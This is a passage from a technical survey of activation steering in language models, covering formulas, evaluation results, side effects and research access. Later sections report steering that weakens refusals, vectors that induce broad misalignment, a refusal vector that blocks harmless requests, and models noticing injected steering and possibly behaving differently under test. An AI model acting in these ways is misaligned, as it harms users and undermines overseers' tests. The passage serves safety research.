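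On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 points in four sizes of LLaMA. On GSM8K, it barely changed the smallest model's score and raised the largest model's from 51.2 to 54.0 percent. These models are old, so the scores are weak evidence of how much DoLa would help a current one.

### One formula for weight edits, adapters and steering

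Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write three kinds of internal edit as changes to one matrix multiplication:

new output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Here h is the input, W and b are the original weights and bias, and m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the edit. With a single strength m, the methods add these amounts to the output:

| Method | Added to the output |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | m(ΔW h + Δb) |
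| LoRA, with thin matrices A and B | m B A h |
| Steering vector | m Δb |

Temperature and logit bias also fit the formula if W is the unembedding matrix U. Temperature corresponds to ΔW = (1/T − 1)U, and the logit bias values go in Δb. The formula therefore distinguishes changes that depend on the input (ΔW h) from changes that don't (Δb), but it doesn't distinguish internal edits from sampling settings.

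Xu and colleagues also propose a theory of what happens as m grows. They compare pairs of answers, one with a target trait and one with its opposite. "Preference" is the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and "utility" is the log-odds that the model gives either answer. For all three methods, preference first changed almost linearly with m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction.

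Their explanation assumes that ordinary activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the farther an edit pushes them from it. If D(m) is the reliability that remains, between 0 and 1, then

```
preference = (p m + q) × D(m) + r
utility    = s × D(m) + t
```

The other letters stand for numbers fitted to the data. Utility has no term that grows with m because the theory assumes the edit doesn't push directly towards or away from well-formed answers.

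These formulas fitted the results from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B closely, with an average R² of at least 0.94 for every method. This is weaker support than it seems, because the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters when D(m) has separate ones for positive and negative m, so it could fit many smooth curves. The fits also use only output probabilities and don't measure how far any activation is from the assumed surface.

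### Where the match is only approximate

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when steering can reproduce fine-tuning. They analyse the type of feed-forward part that most recent models use:

output = W_d × z, where z = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and φ is a nonlinear function. A small change Δh to the input changes the output by about W_d Δz. Small changes to the three matrices produce a term of the same form plus an extra term, ΔW_d z. The W_d Δz terms match if W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. Steering before the feed-forward part can't account for the extra term, but steering after it can. The analysis ignores products of small changes, so it may fail for large edits.

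"Steering" here includes adapters that calculate a different addition for each activation. Adila and colleagues trained such adapters in four models, placing one after every block. Average accuracy on six tasks came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, with only about 0.04 percent as many trained parameters. When they instead trained one fixed vector per block, which is closer to ordinary steering, the gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points.

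Some functions are out of reach for either method alone. Take a block that works on a single number and computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the goal is to output 2x:

- Rescaling F, as fine-tuning its last matrix would, gives x + aF(x). For x = −1, F is 0, so the output stays at −1 instead of −2.
- Rescaling the block's output gives b(x + F(x)). Getting −2 for x = −1 requires b = 2, but then x = 1 gives 4 instead of 2.

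Using both, with a = 0 and b = 2, gives 2x for every input.

Gröger and colleagues measured how much of what LoRA does is the same for every input. With μ as the average activation, they split its effect into two parts:

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW(h − μ)

The first part is constant, so a vector could replace it. On 17 tasks, that part alone kept an average of 85 percent of LoRA's gain. Removing it left 61 percent, and two other removal methods left 84 and 75 percent. Each part can therefore produce much of the gain without the other.

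They also trained one constant vector per block directly. These vectors reached an average accuracy of 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the unmodified models. Fixed vectors look better here than in the results of Adila and colleagues, and the choice of tasks may partly explain the difference. In all 17 tasks, the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. Adila and colleagues also used word problems and long nested calculations, and on the calculations Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points lower with their fixed vectors than with full fine-tuning.

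### Turning a prompt into a weight edit

An instruction at the start of a prompt affects the processing of later tokens only through attention. In 2025, Dherin and colleagues used this fact to convert the instruction's effect into a weight change, and Mazzawi and colleagues build on that result.

Let a be the vector that reaches a feed-forward part without the instruction, and a + δ the vector with it. If W is the part's first matrix, the program needs a change ΔW that makes (W + ΔW)a equal to W(a + δ). This one works:

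ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ ÷ (a · a)

The weight edit has rank one, like a ROME edit. Since δ also reaches the block's output directly through the residual stream, the program adds δ to the block's last bias. The edited block without the instruction then gives exactly the same output for that token as the original block with it.

But a and δ differ for every token, so an exact copy would need new weights at each step. To make a permanent edit, Mazzawi and colleagues average δ over many examples and fit a single ΔW by least squares. The average of δ is a mean-difference steering vector for text with and without the instruction, so their derivation helps explain why averaging works.

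The permanent edit only approximates the effect of the written instruction. With the edit, Gemma 3 1B translated 92.7 percent of French words correctly, compared with 97.4 percent with the instruction. In a test of rewriting toxic sentences, the edit removed as much toxicity as the instruction did, but the results were less similar to the reference answers.

Worked examples in a prompt seem to act differently from adapters, even when they produce similar behaviour. Gröger and colleagues found that the constant part of the examples' effect was nearly at right angles to LoRA's, and that more of the effect depended on the input.

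### Imitating a steering vector with a prompt

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, almost surely, no prompt can produce the same activations as steering. A model has a limited number of possible prompts, and each produces one particular set of activations. These sets are isolated points in a continuous space, so a steered activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them.

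The proof covers random vectors and mean-difference vectors made from at least two examples on each side. If a vector is built to make the activations match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next. "Almost surely" refers to the random initial weights from which training started, so an exact match is possible but has probability zero.

This is a narrow result. A prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing identical activations. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how closely a prompt could reproduce the steered activations. Their proof also doesn't cover quantised models, which store numbers with limited precision.

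In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for such close matches. The method starts with a steering vector that makes a model answer English questions in German, and searches for 20 tokens to put after the question. At each step, it tries many single-token replacements and keeps the version whose activations are closest to the steered ones, measured by squared distance at four layers. It compares activations only at the chat-template tokens between the question and the answer.

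With a separate suffix for each of 30 questions, Gemma-2-2B answered in German 86.7 percent of the time. Adding the steering vector at the same template tokens produced German 90 percent of the time. In Llama-3.2-3B, the suffixes worked for all 30 questions.

The match has several limits. The target was weaker than ordinary steering, which often continues throughout the answer, so the suffixes had less to imitate. A single suffix for all questions also worked less well:

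| Where Akar tested the shared suffix | Answers in German |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 20 questions used in the search | 90.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 30 new questions | 73.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 questions used in the search | 5.0% |

Akar then had GPT-5.5 rewrite the shared suffix as readable text halfway through the search. The final suffix worked on 96.7 percent of the new questions in Gemma-2-2B and all of them in Gemma-2-9B. But the activations it produced were not noticeably closer to the target, so the improvement probably didn't come from imitating the vector more closely. The readable version may have just worked as an instruction to write in German.

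Akar also tested the opposite direction, averaging the changes that the separate suffixes made to Gemma-2-2B's activations and adding the average as a steering vector. At a strength of 2, this produced German answers to 80 percent of the questions. The other behaviour in the study was harder to reproduce with a suffix, so the German result may not extend to other uses of steering.

### The distinction that remains

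The same change can be made as a sampling setting, an activation edit or a weight edit. Controls differ in kind by whether they can treat texts with identical logits differently and whether they change the keys and values that the model stores for later tokens, rather than by which of those three labels applies.

| Control | Can treat texts with identical logits differently | Changes stored keys and values |
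|---|---|---|
| Temperature, logit bias, top-k, top-p | no | no |
| Dividing the unembedding by T (if it is separate from the embedding) | no | no |
| Fixed vector added after the final normalisation | no | no |
| DoLa | yes | no |
| Fixed vector added between the last block and the final normalisation | yes | no |
| Fixed vector added after an earlier block | yes | yes |

Most weight edits in earlier blocks belong in the last row. The changes in the other rows affect later passes only through the token the program chooses, because no attention part takes the last block's output as input.

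For a small steering vector, the difference comes down to one formula:

change in logits ≈ J(h) × αv

J(h) is the matrix of derivatives describing how the rest of the network responds to a small change in h. After the final normalisation, J is the unembedding, so adding a constant vector there changes the logits by the same amounts for every text. At an earlier layer, J depends on the text, so the same vector can have different effects in different texts.

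## How well steering works and what it damages

A steering vector can look impressive in a demonstration and still be of little use. It may work on some inputs and fail on others, or make the model worse at arithmetic, and a written instruction might produce the same change with less trouble. A full evaluation has to answer four questions:

- Does the target behaviour change?
- Does it change on every input?
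- Does anything else change?
- Would a prompt or fine-tuning do better?

Most studies concentrate on whether the behaviour changes, as Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, points out.

### Steering within an accuracy budget

Raj measured how far a vector can move a behaviour when the model may lose only a fixed amount of accuracy on other tasks. He tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), using mean-difference vectors for seven behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Each question offers two answers, and the behaviour score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour.

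For each behaviour, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the layer where the vector moves the behaviour score most, without looking at any other task.
2. At that layer, try strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measure accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene).
3. Take the strength that moves the behaviour most while staying within the budget on all three tests. Then test that setting on new questions without adjusting it.

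The budgets allowed accuracy to drop by 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. A steering strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy was within the budget on every test. If no strength qualified, the model stayed unsteered.

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases. A case passes the final test if the behaviour clearly moves in the intended direction and accuracy again stays within the allowed limit.

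| Budget | Cases with a qualifying strength | Cases that passed on new questions | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The last column leaves out cases with no qualifying strength. Out of all 56, only 16 percent succeeded with a budget of 1 point.

Most of the failures at 1 point came from lost accuracy, since the behaviour still moved in 23 of the 24 cases. Across all the settings, the behaviour score changed by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for choosing and 0.124 on new ones. The effect is therefore stable but modest, making the chosen answer about 12 percentage points more likely.

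The low success rate with a 1-point budget may partly come from statistical uncertainty, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a vector changes whether the model is right on 5 percent of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The average change is zero, but the confidence interval reaches down to about −1.1 points, so this harmless edit exceeds the budget.

Raj also checked whether any push of the same size would have worked. For each setting, he compared the real vector with 20 examples of each of three substitutes:

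- random vectors of the same length
- vectors from the same examples with the labels swapped at random
- random vectors scaled to change the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did

The scaled vectors are the strictest comparison, because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. In the four models, the real vectors moved the behaviour score by an average of 0.08 to 0.17, while the substitutes moved it by −0.01 to 0.01.

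A steering vector can outperform a random vector without being specific to the trait it is named after. In *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals*, Zhao (2026) steered a small Qwen model towards a concise persona. The "concise" vector scored 0.704 on a measure of style, compared with 0.657 for a random vector. But vectors for an honest and a sceptical persona scored 0.687 and 0.675, so they produced a good part of the same effect. Zhao suspects that the descriptions used to create the vectors had too much in common.

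### Losses outside the protected tests

The budget protects only the three tests it includes. With the settings chosen for a 3-point budget, Raj found that accuracy on GSM8K math word problems fell by an average of 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had just 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent, and rose more when the added vector was longer relative to the residual stream.

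Success on two-answer questions didn't always carry over to free writing either. An AI judge rated replies to 24 prompts per behaviour from 0 to 4, without knowing which model or setting had produced them:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

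Steering toward sycophancy increased it, and steering away reduced it. Hallucination rose whichever way the vector pointed, which suggests that steering disturbed the model generally more than it controlled the trait. Raj did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones. The averages also leave out 12 of 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one reply in each set never ended.

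Steering one behaviour can also change another. The angle between the two behaviours' steering vectors only weakly predicts this effect, with a correlation of 0.29 across 1,176 measurements. Anyone who needs the second behaviour to stay the same therefore has to measure it.

### Inputs on which a vector fails or reverses

A steering vector can work well on average but do nothing, or have the opposite effect, on many inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) looked for the cause in the examples used to build each vector. The study covered 36 sets of two-answer questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Earlier research had found this model easy to steer on some sets and hard on others.

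A mean-difference vector was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way. Cosine similarity measures this agreement. It is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In the toy model, two sets of examples can give the same steering vector with very different agreement:

| Pair | Difference, set A | Similarity to average | Difference, set B | Similarity to average |
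|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.9, 1.2) | 0.99 | (−3, 2) | 0.98 |
| 2 | (−1.2, 0.8) | 0.98 | (−2, 3) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (−0.9, 1.0) | 1.00 | (2, −2) | −1.00 |
| Average | (−1, 1) | | (−1, 1) | |

Set A contains the complaints and praise used to make the earlier toy vector. In set B, the difference between the third complaint and its paired praise points in exactly the opposite direction to the average difference. On texts like that complaint, adding the vector would move the activation towards praise.

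Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the positive and negative examples formed separate groups along the vector. If the groups overlap, a single direction doesn't capture the behaviour well, and a longer vector won't fix that. Both measurements need only the training examples, so they can identify an unpromising vector before anyone generates text with it. Changing the wording of the training prompts didn't help much. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors with different directions, but the vectors worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same behaviours. Braun concludes that the way some behaviours are represented in activation space is too complicated for adding one fixed vector to match.

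The right strength also varies from case to case. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, using 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many strengths. An AI judge labelled each reply as too weakly steered, too strongly steered or successful, meaning that it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently.

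Steering succeeded in 11 to 23 percent of replies, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include strengths that were far too low or too high, so they understate how well steering works at a well-chosen strength. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go from too little effect to incoherent replies, while others had a wide useful range. Simple surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to produce, with success rates of 7 to 15 percent, even though a prompt can request capital letters in three words. Steering toward habits such as asking a clarifying question succeeded 13 to 30 percent of the time.

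Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome before the model finished its reply:

1. Generate up to six tokens with the vector in place.
2. Run the same tokens through the model without the vector.
3. At several layers, measure how far the two sets of activations differ and whether the difference points along the steering vector.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier trained on labelled replies.

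For mean-difference vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on concepts from its training set and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms across the three outcomes and has a maximum of 1. The classifier recognised 87 to 93 percent of the replies with too much steering, but often mistook successful replies for those with too little. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

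This shortens the search for a good strength. Trying the 20 most promising strengths for each prompt, and stopping at the first success, worked 98 percent as often as trying all 45 and generated about 11 percent as many tokens.

### Invented facts and repetition

Writing a summary is a harder test of steering than choosing between two answers, because the summary has to stay faithful to a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors changed the summaries' topic, sentiment and reading level.

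At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, the models first invented facts in their summaries that suited the vector, then began repeating words associated with it. Sentiment vectors caused more invention than reading-level vectors, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts but can find few cheerful facts in a gloomy article. Larger models could be steered more strongly before their summaries deteriorated.

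The first stage is more dangerous in practice because a fluent summary with an invented detail looks fine until someone compares it with the source, whereas repetition in a summary is easy to spot.

Measurements inside the model may not reveal the breakdown. When Zhao raised the strength of the "concise" vector from 0.1 to 1.5, the average position of words linked to that persona kept improving in the model's final ranking, from 1,684 to 274. But the text broke into fragments, and the average reply shrank from 209 characters to 42. The useful range was about 0.3 to 1.0, and someone who looked only at the internal measure would have set the strength too high.

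Counting words in the output can also mislead. Zhao withdrew two conclusions based on keyword rules after finding that the rules agreed with an AI judge's labels barely more often than chance.

### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

A vector that passes all these tests may still be a poor choice if a sentence in the prompt works better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to answer an ordinary instruction and work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer.

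An AI judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that ignores the question and writes only about bridges therefore gets nothing. For each steering method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. These are the average scores over two layers of each model:

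| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering vector trained on example replies | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it acts on activations. Prompting worked much better in the larger model, while mean-difference steering performed the same. The steering methods were much more competitive at detecting concepts. Scoring texts with the linear probe's direction ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94 percent of the time, but the same direction was among the worst for steering.

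The choice of concepts probably favours prompting, because it is easy to request a particular word or topic in a prompt. The concepts came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

### Later methods that narrowed the gap

Some of the poor results came from how researchers had picked their features. A sparse-autoencoder feature can become active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output, which nearly tripled the feature scores on Gemma-2-9B. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled examples to choose and label features, and came close to AxBench's LoRA score. The original comparison therefore underrated sparse autoencoders, although the second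 method needs the kind of supervision that they were supposed to avoid.

Training the vector helps more. Gröger and colleagues, whose constant vectors matched LoRA on multiple-choice tasks, also trained one vector per block of Gemma-2-2B and tested them on AxBench. The vectors scored 0.867, and their own LoRA scored 0.914. Both scores are well above LoRA's in the original comparison, so tuning probably explains some of the differences between studies.

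*HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network to read a written instruction and produce a steering vector for it. This worked nearly as well as prompting on instructions from its training set, but less well on new ones. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a vector to imitate what a prompt does to the activations, with a strength that varies from token to token. It beat both prompting and LoRA in the two settings it tested because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model they also became noticeably less relevant to the question.

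That trade-off appears across many methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. In addition to the usual scores, it measured knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. No activation-steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

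The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is a change in a score that runs from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
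| *Steer Like the LLM* | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

The vectors came from English examples. In other languages, most of them still produced the concept, but the answers were less relevant to the question. The overall ranking depends partly on how much weight each side effect gets. Yang and colleagues weighted eleven measures equally, and someone who cared only about mathematics might choose differently.

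Steering does better on some other tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found prompting strongest on AxBench, but its own steering method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. In the summarisation study, Braun and colleagues found that steering gave more control than prompting in small models and about the same in large ones. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the text.

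Combining steering with a matching prompt worked best. To shift the sentiment of Gemma-3-12B's summaries by about half a point on the study's scale, steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5, while adding the prompt reduced this to 0.5. The lower strength is well below the level at which the text broke down.

It usually makes sense to try a prompt first. A steering vector becomes more attractive when the prompt doesn't work well enough, when a behaviour needs adjusting in small steps, or when the model is too small to follow instructions well.

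### Weaker refusals and broad misalignment

Tests of knowledge or fluency may not reveal damage to a model's safety training. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen2.5-7B to be more corrigible, which sounds like a safety improvement, raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 28.7 to 45.0 percent. This may be because a model that accepts correction more readily also gives in to other requests more readily.

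Their remedy adjusts the vector v by gradient descent to minimise

```
loss = ‖z(v) − z(original vector)‖²   on harmless prompts
     + λ × ‖z(v) − z(no vector)‖²     on harmful prompts
```

Here z is the activation at a later layer, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The new vector has much the same effect as the old one on ordinary prompts and as little effect as possible on dangerous ones. With 32 prompts of each kind, the method kept the intended change, and the model complied with harmful requests less often than it did without steering.

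The same method can repair a vector that makes a model refuse too much. In Qwen2.5-7B, a refusal vector reduced harmful compliance from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but it also reduced full answers to harmless requests from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. The repaired vector raised full answers to 61.3 percent, but most of the protection was lost because harmful compliance rose to 27.5 percent. The unsteered model complied with 28.7 percent of harmful requests in one experiment and 32.5 percent in the other, so differences of a few points mean little here.

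A vector can also carry over the effects of bad training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering alone could cause it. They fine-tuned a copy of each model on insecure code and ran the original and the copy on the same coding requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as the steering vector and added it to the original model at a few layers.

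This table shows the percentage of replies to harmful requests that were both harmful and coherent:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

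The requests concerned subjects such as disinformation and illegal goods, which were unrelated to the vector's source. The steered models also put less stray code into their answers than the fine-tuned ones did. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result doesn't apply to steering in general.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less alarming than it looks, for two reasons. First, Cao and colleagues multiplied the vector by 3, so steering changed the model more at those layers than fine-tuning had changed the copy. Second, the tests consist of openly harmful requests, so they measure a loss of refusals, whereas the original research on emergent misalignment found models that could still refuse such requests but gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions.

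The effect also depends heavily on strength. In separate runs on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 percent at 2.5, then fell to 12.8 percent at 3 and zero at 5. Only 4 of the model's 313 replies at 5 were coherent, so the zero doesn't mean the model was safe again. The main comparison found a much higher rate at a strength of 3, 23.3 percent, so the exact figures are uncertain.

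People who download steering vectors risk getting one that has a harmless label but came from a badly trained model. Testing the model's weights alone won't detect this, so safety tests have to run with the vector attached.

### Whether models resist or notice steering

Some behaviours are much harder to induce than others. Braun and colleagues easily made summaries more positive or negative, but toxicity vectors had almost no effect below a strength of about 2, and at that strength the text was already degrading. They attribute the weak effect to safety training. But a moderate strength did produce toxic summaries when the prompt also asked for them.

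This kind of resistance can occur without the model detecting the change, because later layers may respond weakly to a direction or turn the change into something else. Zhao followed an added vector through a 24-layer model. The change in the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the vector at the layer where it was added, 0.42 five layers later and 0.18 at the end. This decline doesn't prove that the model was correcting the change, because a layer that acts on a signal also adds new directions.

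In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice steering. Lindsey added a vector for a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The model almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. This is better evidence that it notices steering than naming the concept, which the vector could cause simply by making related words more likely.

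If models become better at detecting artificial changes to their internal states, steering will be harder to use as a test, because a model that detects the change may behave differently from one in which the same state arises naturally.

### Why studies keep the sampling settings fixed

Researchers usually use one decoding method throughout an experiment. Raj used greedy decoding for the word problems and the open-ended replies, so that any difference between two texts came from the vector. Zhao sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. Greedy decoding needs only one reply per prompt, which helps when an experiment covers several layers and dozens of strengths. Two-answer tests don't need a decoding method, because researchers can read the probabilities of the two answers directly.

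Fixed sampling settings make a vector's effect easier to isolate, but they also affect how large the effect looks. In the toy model, the vector (−1, 1) gradually raises the probability of "bad" from 0.19 at a strength of 0 to 0.79 at a strength of 1. Greedy decoding hides this gradual change because it gives "good" at every strength below 0.25 and "bad" at every strength above it. The same vector therefore appears useless in an experiment below that strength and perfectly effective in one above it.

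Temperature changes the effect too. With strength α and temperature T, the log-odds of "bad" against "good" in the toy model are

(4α − 1) ÷ T

At a strength of 1, "bad" has a probability of 0.79 at temperature 1 and 0.59 at temperature 2, so a strength chosen at one temperature may be too weak at another. A high temperature can also make a real model's long answers collapse, as La Rosa found in several open-weight models. A vector that already strains the model might bring on that collapse sooner, but an experiment at a single temperature can't detect this.

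Greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, so it also rules out measuring variety. Someone who wants ten different story ideas could raise the temperature or steer towards originality, but neither Raj nor Zhao compares the two. A fair test would generate many replies per prompt at several temperatures and several steering strengths, then compare their variety at equal quality.

It would also have to determine whether a steered model produces more varied text because the vector has introduced new ideas or only because it has flattened the probabilities, which a higher temperature would also do. At a strength of 0.25, the toy vector gives all three words the same probability, which temperature could only approach at extremely high values. At a strength of 1, it makes the probabilities more concentrated than they are without steering.

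## Who can look inside and what they use it for

Customers of hosted models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can't access the models' layers. Intermediate levels of access, between seeing only a model's text and having its weights, allow some methods of inspecting or steering its internals but not others.

### What each level of access permits

| Access | What it permits | Who usually has it |
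|---|---|---|
| Text only | changing the prompt and reading the reply | customers of the newest hosted models |
| Output probabilities | measuring how likely an answer is, choosing tokens by a rule of one's own | customers of some hosted models |
| Activations through a remote service | probing, patching and steering a model on someone else's machines | researchers, mostly with open-weight models |
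| Full weights | all of the above, plus weight edits, fine-tuning and saved copies | the developer, or anyone if the model is open-weight |

Not all auditors define black-box, grey-box and white-box access the same way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies token probabilities, a choice of sampling method and a view of some activations as grey-box access. By that standard, OpenAI and Anthropic moved customers towards black-box access when they withdrew sampling settings. In the same paper, white-box access adds the ability to change activations and to fine-tune with any training objective, though the weights can stay on the developer's servers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), white-box access includes the weights, so a company that promises an auditor white-box access may or may not be offering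 them.

Some measurements take much less computation when the evaluator can see token probabilities. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Sure" once in a thousand replies. An evaluator who sees only text needs about 100,000 replies to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, whereas the token probabilities give the rate in a single pass. This doesn't work for longer behaviours, because a model can word them in too many ways to add up all their probabilities.

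The same numbers can reveal part of a model's design. In the toy model, the logit of "fine" is always halfway between the other two. Someone who collected logits for many prompts would notice that only two of the three vary independently, and could conclude that the residual stream has two entries. With enough sets of logits from GPT-2, the same method would give 768 entries. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could learn the size of a closed model's internal vectors from its output probabilities.

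People who hold a model's weights have the most freedom. They can remove its safety training, and the publisher can't take back copies they have already downloaded. But many of them can't run the largest models. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and vLLM needs at least eight GB300 graphics processors to run it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

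### Running experiments on NDIF

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers access to the internals of large open-weight models that it keeps running on its own hardware. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the service as free for research and education, but users need a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They can run experiments by writing code with nnsight or by using a web page that requires no programming.

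In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, an experiment goes through five steps:

1. The user's computer downloads the model's skeleton, which has the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. The model's publisher controls who can download it.
2. The nnsight library turns the user's code into a graph that records which activations each operation reads or replaces.
3. The computer sends this graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. If the model needs several machines, each holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
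4. The model processes the prompt, and the server carries out the user's operations between the model's own.
5. The user's computer downloads the values that the code marked with `.save()`.

Several people can share one copy of the model because an edit applies only to the request that contains it. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, instead let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. That made sharing unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy, which is expensive for a large model.

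Running the edit on the server also avoids moving activations over the internet. Petals, an older service, sends the residual stream to the user's computer for editing and back. The residual stream at one layer of Qwen3-8B takes up about 67 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. Sending it would take more than a second in each direction over the 60-megabyte-per-second connection that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used in their comparison. In a patching experiment, NDIF can calculate the difference between two logits on the server and return only that number.

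The researchers compared NDIF with running models on a computing cluster, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while NDIF's models were already loaded. Communication with NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so activation patching was faster on NDIF for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

### From open-weight models to the strongest closed ones

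NDIF has no access to closed models such as Claude. Researchers who use it or run models themselves have to judge how far their findings apply to stronger systems.

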